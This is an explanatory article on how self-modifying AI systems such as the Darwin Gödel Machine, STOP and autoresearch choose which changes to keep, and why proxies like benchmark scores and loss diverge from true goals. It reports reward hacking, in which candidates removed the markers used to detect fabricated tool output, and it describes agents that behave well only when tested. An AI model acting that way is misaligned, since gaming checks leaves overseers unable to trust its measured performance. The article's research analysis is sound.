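# Choosing the measure that guides a self-modifying AI system: loss, benchmark score and cost as selection criteria

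## How a self-modifying system decides which change to keep

A self-modifying AI system changes its own code, its prompts or the training of its own model. Nearly all the systems that researchers have built make a change, measure the changed version, and keep it if the result is good. Programmers have tuned software this way by hand for decades, but now a language model writes the changes and another program accepts or rejects them, dozens of times in a row, without a person judging each one. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which measure that program uses. It may be the model's loss (roughly, its average error when it predicts text), its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), or the money and time it uses, none of which is exactly what the designers want.

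### The loop and its parts

The procedure is a self-modification loop, and it has four steps:

1. Propose. A language model, or some other generator, writes a change to the current system. The changed version is a candidate.
2. Evaluate. The candidate runs on a test, and the test returns a number.
3. Compare. A program sets this number against a threshold, or against the number of the incumbent, which is the best version accepted so far.
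4. Keep or discard. A candidate that passes becomes the new incumbent, and the next change starts from there.

The number or rule that settles step 3 is the selection criterion. The automatic check that applies it is a gate.

A baker wants to make bread that people enjoy. Each Monday she changes one thing in the recipe, and on Saturday she counts the loaves sold that week. She keeps the change if the count beats her best week so far. Enjoyment is her true objective, which is what she wants whether or not anyone can measure it. Loaves sold is a proxy, a quantity she can count and uses in place of enjoyment. The two may rise together for months, but sales also rise when the shop across the road closes for a week or when a cheaper flour lets her cut the price. Because she never measures enjoyment, her method can't distinguish such a week from a real improvement. A self-modification loop has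 the same problem, because step 2 returns only the proxy.

### Proof as the criterion

The strictest criterion replaces testing with proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite will be beneficial.

The program starts with a problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms in formal logic that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present moment to the end of its life:

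u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the internal state of the machine, Env the state of its environment, r(t) the reward at time step t, and T the last step. The proof searcher works through pairs of possible rewrites and attempted proofs, looking for a proof that utility is higher if the machine switches to the rewrite at a given time than if it does not. Once it finds one, the machine switches. The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

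Not switching means continuing to search, so the value of not switching already includes any better rewrite that the searcher might find later. A rewrite that passes this comparison is therefore worth more than waiting for a later one. Schmidhuber concludes that each accepted change is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. Measuring candidates doesn't give this guarantee, because it only shows that one version did better than another on a test.

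A Gödel machine's proof shows that a rewrite raises utility, but a person has to write the utility function. Schmidhuber describes an unattractive case in which the machine is rewarded for repeating, as fast as possible, a single action that stimulates its pleasure centre. It may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because it can get more reward without that software. The machine may even replace its utility function, though only with one that is provably better by the standard of the old one. The utility function is still a proxy, though a formal one, and the proof does not establish that it matches what the designers wanted.

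Measurement replaced proof as the way to choose changes because the necessary proofs are unattainable in practice. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that a machine with limited time and memory must ignore every improvement it cannot prove within those limits. For present systems, that means ignoring nearly every improvement of interest. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that a given change to an AI system will help without making restrictive assumptions about the system. Their example is a seemingly helpful change, giving a coding assistant an extra tool for running tests. The effect depends on the task and how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms,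 which nobody has, for how billions of learned weights respond to a new instruction.

Schmidhuber used a limit of measurement as an argument for proof. In general, the value of a program can only be measured over the machine's whole life, so the machine could fully test only one. Any practical test must be much shorter, so its result is only a proxy for long-run value, whatever it measures.

Earlier systems chose which changes to keep in different ways. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues used a "success-story algorithm", which periodically reviewed past self-modifications and undid those that had not been followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but its selection criterion was in effect its user's judgment. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren,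 Chen and colleagues, 2026), it relied heavily on the user to interpret its output and prune unproductive rules by hand.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code, but replaced the required proof that a change would help with a benchmark test. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, has become the standard example of self-modification guided by measurement.

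Its subject is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness. The harness is the code around the model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and search. The model is frozen, meaning its weights never change, and the loop edits only the harness, an ordinary repository of Python code. This suits trial and error because, as Ren and colleagues note, changes to a harness are faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to a model. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files.

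Each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and writes a feature request for one general improvement. The parent then edits its own code to implement the request, and the modified code is the candidate. The candidate attempts a set of coding tasks, and its score is the share it solves.

The gate in this system is lenient. A candidate enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even when it scores below its parent. The score matters at the next draw, because it affects which agents get to produce further candidates. For an agent i with score αᵢ and nᵢ working children already in the archive, Zhang and colleagues compute

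sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 (αᵢ − 0.5)))  and  hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

and draw parents with probability proportional to sᵢ × hᵢ. The first factor rewards a high score and rises most steeply around 50%. The second is a novelty bonus, which shrinks as an agent accumulates offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, against 0.047 for an agent that solves a fifth of them. After nine working children the stronger agent's weight has fallen to 0.05, and the two stand about level. No agent's chance drops to zero, except that one with a perfect score is no longer eligible.

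One reason to keep weak agents is that they can lead to better ones. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded them. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, which always modified its own latest working copy, and a version in which the unmodified first agent wrote all the changes. Both ended with lower scores than the full system.

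The published gains come from 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of reported problems in real Python projects, with hidden tests that check whether a fix works. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of 200 SWE-bench tasks. The best hand-built open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025 scored 51.0% on the same tasks. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the loop used, and from 14.2% to 30.7% when Zhang and colleagues ran the first and the best agent on the full benchmark. The changes behind the gains are sensible engineering. The best agents could view a file by line ranges and replace single strings, made several attempts at a task, and tried again when an attempt had altered only test files.

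This counts as self-improvement only if a higher benchmark score means better coding and better coding means a better ability to modify oneself. The paper states both assumptions. Zhang and colleagues support the first by moving the finished agents to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model than the one used in the search, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, against 19.0% for the first agent. With o3-mini the figures were 33.0% and 23.0%. This is good evidence that the improvements were not tied to one model, although the 200 tasks appear to be those the loop had already used. The Polyglot agent gained only 1.3 points over the first agent with one substitute model and 1.2 with the other, compared with 16.5 with the model it had evolved with. These results suggest that most of the Polyglot gain was specific to one pairing of harness and model, though Zhang and colleagues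 count them as a sign of generality too.

The machine also produced some clear reward hacking, in which the measured score rises without a matching gain in the true objective. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that, in a side experiment, some candidates removed the markers that a check for made-up tool output relied on.

### Five systems and their criteria

Other systems follow the same four steps but differ in what they edit, what they measure, and who can see the measure. This last difference affects how well the search goes.

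An early case is STOP, which edits an "improver": a program that takes a piece of code and a utility function, and calls a language model to produce better code. In each round the improver works on its own source code. As *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) writes it, the improver of round t is

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

where L is the language model and û the "meta-utility", a score for how much an improver raises results on ordinary downstream tasks. The paper offers this choice of criterion as an intuition: a program that is good at improving other solutions may also be good at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues object that downstream tasks do not always call on the abilities which self-modification needs, and chose coding tasks for that reason. STOP shows the language model the source code of the utility function. When the developers replaced the code with a description in English,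 non-trivial improvements became less frequent. A visible criterion therefore helps the search. It also gives the model the details it would need to write code that suits the formula and little else.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, edits programs that solve a user's problem but not its own code, so it is self-modifying only in a loose sense. Its selection step is still the same as in a system that edits its own code. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it maintains a population of programs, has a language model vary some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user typically supplies. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs near the top of the ranking return to the database, and the ranking balances the score against diversity in features such as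 program length.

The remaining two systems differ in how much of the scoring the agent can see. In autoresearch, a small public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the agent reads the score and then keeps or reverts its change, according to Data Science Dojo. In AIDE², the subject of *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the agent sees one score, the search signal, while it works on a task. A separate held-out evaluation, which uses data or tasks the agent never sees, determines the agent's grade.

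| System | What the loop edits | What it measures | Who can see the measure | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver program | Gain on downstream tasks (meta-utility) | The language model, which receives the utility function's source code | *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The harness of a coding agent | Share of SWE-bench or Polyglot tasks solved | On SWE-bench, the diagnosing model sees the hidden tests; the agent at work on the task does not | Zhang and colleagues |
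| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a user's problem | Score from an evaluator, usually the user's own | The user; the language model receives programs that scored well | *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* |
| autoresearch | One file with the model, optimiser and training loop | Validation loss, in bits per byte, after a five-minute training run | The agent, which reads the score after each run | Data Science Dojo |
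| AIDE² | The code of a research agent | A private grade from held-out scores across tasks | The research agent sees the search signal; the grade stays private | *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* |

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent never sees the hidden tests during a task, but the o1 model that suggests the next change sees both the tests and their results. The agent then receives o1's suggestion as an instruction. Although o1 is prompted to suggest improvements that are not specific to any one repository or problem, some information about the tests can still reach the next version of the harness through its suggestion.

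### What a usable criterion has to be

Because a criterion has to work inside a loop, none of these developers chose theirs solely by how well it expressed what they wanted. The loop imposes four requirements on a criterion.

The measure has to be computable, so that a program can calculate it without human involvement. EURISKO did not meet this requirement. Meeting it can take a lot of human work beforehand. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who knew their fields but could not write down at the outset what a good answer was. They spent many months with AlphaEvolve uncovering hidden constraints and finding reward functions that led it to valid solutions.

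The measure also has to be cheap to run. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing one candidate on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and that the whole run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks. At that rate, testing all 80 candidates on 200 tasks each would have cost about $93,000. Instead, they tested every candidate on 10 tasks, then gave 50 more to those that could still edit code. Only a candidate that passed 40% of its tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive went on to the remaining 140. On Polyglot, which has short exercises, they used a cheaper model, and 60 tasks cost about $5.

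Third, the measure must be repeatable. If the same candidate scores 45% today and 38% tomorrow, whether it passes the gate depends partly on chance. Some of this variation is unavoidable because language models give varying answers to the same question, and Zhang and colleagues considered the noise in their preliminary runs when they set the 40% threshold. Developers can keep other conditions constant by using fixed tasks, fixed tests and a sealed environment.

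Finally, the measure must be fine enough to register small improvements. The score on a 10-task test changes in steps of ten percentage points, so a harness edit worth three points will usually not change it. With 60 tasks, the steps are 1.7 points. This also matters at the top of the scale, because a fixed evaluator can distinguish only a limited number of versions. Once an agent has learned everything the evaluator distinguishes, improvement slows or stalls, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026).

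These demands conflict, because adding tasks makes a score finer and steadier but also more expensive. The usual solution is to make each task smaller and more uniform, with an answer that a program can check, but this narrows what the score measures. Requiring a computable score excludes whatever only a person can judge, such as whether a colleague could maintain the code next year. Keeping the cost low excludes work that takes days, and requiring repeatability excludes open situations in which other people react.

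The Darwin Gödel Machine's first 60 SWE-bench tasks come from two software projects, 35 from the web framework Django and 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx. The other 140 tasks add only one more project, the astronomy library Astropy. Most of these tasks either belong to a subset designed to represent the benchmark or extend that subset, and nobody set out to produce a Django specialist. For most of the run, though, the tasks measured only skill with Django and Sphinx.

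A narrow criterion can work well. If a mathematician wants the largest set of points with a certain property, a program can verify the property and count the points, so the proxy comes very close to the objective. AlphaEvolve owes some of its success to problems of this type. Its users spent months on hidden constraints, which suggests that even for these problems, matching the proxy to the objective takes work. There is no comparable check for a general goal such as "a better coding agent".

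The wider principle is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about UK monetary policy in 1975, he observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on Keith Hoskin's work on accountability. In a self-modification loop, the regularity is that agents which score higher also tend to be better agents. The pressure comes from selection and grows with the number of candidates the loop tries. Goodhart had in mind people, who change their behaviour when a policy gives them reason to. A loop can produce the same effect without anyone reacting, because it keeps whatever raises the score. Over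 several rounds this can cause drift, in which the true objective falls even though every accepted change raised the proxy. Goodhart's law is an adage with no quantities, so a designer cannot use it to predict how many candidates a loop can try before the measure becomes unreliable, or whether the regularity will weaken a little or fail completely.

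## Why the best-scoring candidate is usually worse than its score

A simple formula for the score puts numbers on Goodhart's law. Give each candidate a true value V, and let the test return

M = V + E

where E is the error: everything that moves the score without moving the true value, such as luck in the run or tasks that happen to suit one candidate. Assume that V and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with its centre at zero, so that zero stands for the average candidate. Write v for the standard deviation of the true values and e for that of the errors. These are the typical sizes of the real differences and of the mistakes.

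The test favours no candidate in advance, but choosing the top score introduces a bias. A candidate comes top because V is high, because E is high, or most often because both are, so the winner's error is usually positive. A candidate with score m has an expected true value of

m × v² / (v² + e²)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a slightly more general version of this result. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates.

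The expected top score rises with the number of candidates. Let aₙ be the expected largest of n independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. For 100 draws it is about 2.51. The winner's expected score is aₙ × √(v² + e²), where v is the standard deviation of the candidates' true values and e is that of the measurement error. With 100 candidates and v and e both at 1, the winner's expected score is about 3.5 and its expected true value is half that, about 1.8. If e is 3 instead, the expected score rises to about 7.9, but the expected true value is only a tenth of that and falls to about 0.8.

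| Candidates | Winner's score (error 1) | Its true value | Winner's score (error 3) | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 1.2 |

In this model, adding candidates always helps, but each one helps less than the last, because aₙ grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n). The winner's score grows faster than its true value, so the gap between them widens.

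These figures compare the winner with the average candidate, but a loop needs to beat the incumbent, and many changes to a working program make it worse. Suppose the average candidate is worth 1 less than the incumbent and the error has a standard deviation of 3. The best-scoring of 100 candidates then scores about 6.9 above the incumbent's true value but is worth about 0.2 less than the incumbent. A gate would accept it, and such losses can build up over many rounds. Decision analysts call the winner's shortfall relative to its score the optimizer's curse. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) calls the combination of this curse and Goodhart's law "Goodhart's curse".

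### Eighty agents of equal ability

The effect is easiest to see when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose 80 agents each attempt the same 60 tasks, and every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. The standard deviation of one agent's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of the 80 scores is expected to be about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean (a₈₀), which is about 16 points, so the best agent would score about 66%. On a second test, its expected score would be 50%.

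This scale is realistic, since the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds and tested most of its serious SWE-bench candidates on 60 tasks. But an even chance on every task is the worst case. If every agent always solved 20 of the tasks, never solved another 20, and had an even chance on each of the rest, the best of the 80 would appear about 9 points better than average.

Luck of this size can't explain the machine's 30-point rise on SWE-bench. It seems more likely to have inflated the Polyglot gain, which was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks the loop had used. Selecting a lucky candidate would produce that drop, but so would a harness that had adapted to those 50 tasks, and we can't tell from the published scores which happened.

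### Four ways for a score and a goal to separate

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and random error is only one of them. They describe a regulator who cannot observe the goal and so accepts every state of the world in which a metric reaches some threshold. A gate likewise accepts every candidate that reaches its threshold.

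The calculations above show *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects on the difference between the proxy and the goal. In a loop, an agent becomes the incumbent because it happened to pass several tasks whose outcomes were uncertain. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect is unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest variant to beat, by applying Bayes' rule. The two views are compatible. A designer can use the fraction v² / (v² + e²) to work out how far to mark down a winning score, but if all candidates took the same test, their scores are all marked down in the same proportion and the same candidate still wins. Statistical corrections can improve the choice itself only with more information, for instance when some scores rest on fewer tasks than others.

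*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal fails. The relation may have been a simplification that fitted only ordinary cases. For example, if a loop scores patches with a learned reviewer, and better-commented patches tend to be better among ordinary ones, the winning patches may be mostly comments after enough selection. The relation itself can also change at some threshold. For example, cutting an agent's instructions saves money and does no harm until a cut removes the line about running the tests.

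*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a quantity that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Careful programmers write many tests and also write good code, so the number of tests in a project predicts its quality. If a loop rewards that number, a candidate can add hundreds of trivial tests without improving the code. Manheim and Garrabrant use this category only for interventions. They class the same mistake as regressional or extremal when someone only selects among existing states. A self-modification loop both intervenes and selects, because a language model writes the changes and a gate then selects which to keep.

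*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. An example would be a candidate that recognises the test environment and works carefully only there. One form, the cobra effect, is named after a story about British India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. The Darwin Gödel Machine candidates that removed the markers used to detect made-up tool output are a borderline case. This is a cobra effect if the agent was pursuing the score, but if the search merely came across an edit that raised the score, it is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart.

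### When very large errors are possible

Under a bell curve, very large errors almost never happen, and the reassuring part of the calculation (more selection always helps) depends on this. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what happens otherwise. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

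e^(tx) × P(E > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

In one model, a candidate's score is its true value V plus an error E, and a gate accepts only candidates that score above a threshold, which rises without limit. Suppose V and E are independent, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, the expected true value of the accepted candidates also rises without limit. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, in a slightly stronger sense than the standard one, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, the expected true value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates. This happens because an enormous score then almost always comes from one enormous error, and much more rarely from a very good candidate with a moderately lucky test.

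A flaw in the test has a similar effect, even if the score cannot exceed 100%. Suppose that, in the example with both standard deviations at 1, one candidate in a thousand hits a bug that gives it full marks regardless of its quality. Among 100 candidates, there is about a 10% chance that at least one hits the bug, and the winner's expected true value is 1.6 instead of 1.8. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is 63% and the expected value drops to 0.8. With 10,000, the expected value is almost zero, because a candidate with the bug nearly always wins and is no better than average. A loop with such a flaw can seem to work in a short trial and fail when its developers give it more computing power.

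Kwa and colleagues were mainly concerned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to earn a high score from a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. Developers usually add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's behaviour P has moved from the old behaviour Q:

KL = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

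If the error is heavy-tailed, the penalty may not protect the true objective. A policy (a rule for choosing actions or answers) can behave normally almost all the time but, on rare occasions, give an answer whose reward far exceeds what the answer is worth. The policy's average reward can then be arbitrarily high and its KL divergence arbitrarily small, while its true value is no better than before.

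For two open reward models, the evidence pointed to light tails. Both models' rewards for 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. For random text, one model's rewards also looked approximately normal, while the other's were ambiguous. A direct search for extreme inputs found only modest rewards. However, these tests measured the reward, not the error. Kwa and colleagues' favourable theorems also require error and true value to be independent, which they expect is not the case in practice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail determines whether further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal (the weak law) or harmful to it (the strong law).

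### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

Selection can also do harm without any noise, if the proxy measures some of what matters perfectly and omits the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value.

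Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer's utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Take starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, and put the floors at zero:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
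|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation raises utility at first because the proxy attributes were too low. Halfway through, it starts to reduce utility, and the loss is greatest at the end, where utility falls by 1.86 points as the proxy gains its last 0.14.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its floor. Their main theorem shows that this is disastrous when, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that no gain in one attribute can make up for an unlimited loss in another. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided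 that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

The theorem also assumes that utility rises with every attribute, that the proxy rises with each attribute it includes, that more of any attribute uses up some of the shared resource, and that the robot pushes the proxy as high as it can go. A coding agent meets these assumptions in part. Its context window and running time are limited, so a harness that uses all of both to pass hidden tests has less left for writing readable code or asking the user what he meant. But some qualities the proxy omits can be kept without using either resource, and a loop that stops after 80 candidates is far from pushing the proxy to its limit.

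Small errors in what a proxy includes can do as much harm as omissions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that equals the true reward except at one intermediate step, which it rewards with a twentieth of the final reward. Reaching the final goal means a long wait before the next reward, so an agent that maximises the average proxy reward stays at the intermediate step permanently.

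### When no choice of candidate can go wrong

Some proxies are safe however hard anyone optimises them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite order:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here π and π′ are the policies, and J₁ and J₂ are their expected total rewards under the two measures. If no such pair of policies exists, the measures are unhackable, and a policy with a higher proxy reward than another never has a lower true reward.

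In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

When the set of policies is rich enough, no nontrivial proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues' first theorem applies to any set that contains an open region, in which a policy's probabilities can change slightly in every direction. On such a set, two measures are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If two such functions rank policies differently and neither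 is constant, some small change within the open region raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the set to policies with nearly the best proxy reward does not help, because the restricted set still contains an open region.

A finite set of policies can avoid this problem, because it may not contain the policy that would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, it has eight policies, and the proxy that ignores the kitchen is safe. If it can clean each room with any probability, the same proxy becomes hackable, even though neither measure has changed. Cleaning only the attic, one day in ten, scores 0.1 on both measures, while cleaning only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

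Under the second theorem of Skalse and colleagues, for any finite set of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. This correction does not change the main conclusion.

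A loop with 80 candidates has a finite set, so the impossibility result does not rule out a safe criterion for it. The theorem guarantees only that such a criterion exists, and a benchmark chosen in advance is unlikely to be one. In the first example of this section, where real differences and errors were equally large, the score puts a quarter of candidate pairs in the wrong order, while an unhackable measure cannot put any in the wrong order. Restricting what the loop may edit helps because it removes candidates that the measure would overrate and limits how far an omitted attribute can fall.

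Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts a pair even if no search would ever find it, and their proofs cover only simplified environments with finitely many states and actions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test that suits a loop better. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. If the incumbent is the base policy, the test is whether the new version has a lower true reward than the version it replaced.

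### Measured curves of overoptimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true value changes as optimization against a proxy increases. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and treated its score as the "gold" score. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels to serve as proxies.

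They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, which amounts to a single round of selection among n candidates. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself to raise the proxy score. They measured the distance from the original model as d = √KL, and for best-of-n sampling KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed

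R(d) = d (α − β d) for best-of-n sampling
R(d) = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy and on the method.

The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, round numbers chosen for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates. The gold score is already 1.18 with 100 candidates, and it falls back to 1.16 with 60,000, although the winner's proxy score is much higher. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, its gold score peaks at about 1.36 when d ≈ 2.72.

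Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then found that its prediction held up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training labels gave better gold scores. A larger language model peaked at nearly the same distance as a smaller one. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline after the peak mainly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart under a bell curve would only flatten the rise. The experiment could not show adversarial effects because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy. It also left out the gap between a labeller's choices and what people want.

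The same general rise and fall has also appeared with other methods and newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact equation.

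Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They derive that the achievable gain grows roughly like

√( min(log M, K) )

where M is now the number of human comparisons that trained the proxy and K the permitted KL divergence. Pressure beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Under this law, 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) raise the attainable gain by only about 40%.

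Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score each proxy could reach followed the predicted curve closely, and nearly as closely when a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm. Aouad and colleagues compare the problem to picking among independent draws from a bell curve on noisy evidence, which is the model at the start of this section. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training the policy. Candidates in a self-modification loop also depart from the bell-curve model because they descend from one another, so they can inherit whatever made the test overrate their parent.

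## Training loss and other quick measures of a trained model

How misleading selection is depends on the error in the measure used. When a loop changes how a language model is trained, developers often use loss to select among the changes, which has much less random error than a benchmark score and takes only minutes to obtain. But loss measures how well a model predicts text, and few developers care only about text prediction.

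### How loss works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. The loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is to base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Researchers also report perplexity, which is e^L for a loss of L nats.

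The sentence "The cat sat." occupies 12 bytes. Suppose a model splits it into four tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/8, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/2. These correspond to 3, 6, 4 and 1 bits, or 14 in total, so the loss is 3.5 bits per token. Another model splits the sentence into six shorter tokens and also uses 14 bits. Its loss is only 2.3 bits per token, although it predicts the sentence no better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same result, 14/12 = 1.17 bits per byte. A candidate therefore can't improve its bits per byte merely by splitting the text into smaller pieces.

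Developers usually calculate validation loss, which is the loss on text they kept out of the training data. It reflects even small improvements, because almost any change to a model shifts the probabilities of almost all tokens. It is also precise when averaged over many tokens. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over 10 million tokens has a standard error of about 0.001 nats, or somewhat more because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

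Loss is also hard to fake. If P is the distribution that the text comes from and Q the distribution that the model predicts, the expected loss is

L = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P. A model can therefore lower its expected loss on hidden text only by predicting that kind of text better, and false confidence raises the loss.

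This argument fails if the model has trained on the test text, since it can then recite what it memorised. It also fails if an edit to the model's code accidentally gives the model access to the token it is supposed to predict. The loss then falls towards zero, but the model becomes useless for writing because the next token doesn't exist yet when the model generates text.

### Five minutes of training

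Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) bases nearly all its decisions on this number. It trains a small language model, with about 50 million parameters by default, on a single graphics processor (GPU). It has three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation, and the agent may not change it. The second, about 630 lines long, holds the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it, from the number of layers to the learning rate. In the third, a person tells the agent in plain English what to explore and which limits to respect.

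The agent first runs the training file unchanged to get a baseline. According to Data Science Dojo, it then forms a hypothesis, edits the training file and starts a run, logging the output. The run stops after five minutes of training, not counting start-up and compilation. The agent reads the validation score, in bits per byte, and the peak memory use from the log. If the score has improved, the agent commits the change to git, the version-control system. Otherwise, it restores the old file. The agent can complete about 12 runs in an hour and about 100 overnight. Karpathy's announcement, quoted by Garry's List, describes the result as a growing series of commits, each with a lower validation loss than the last.

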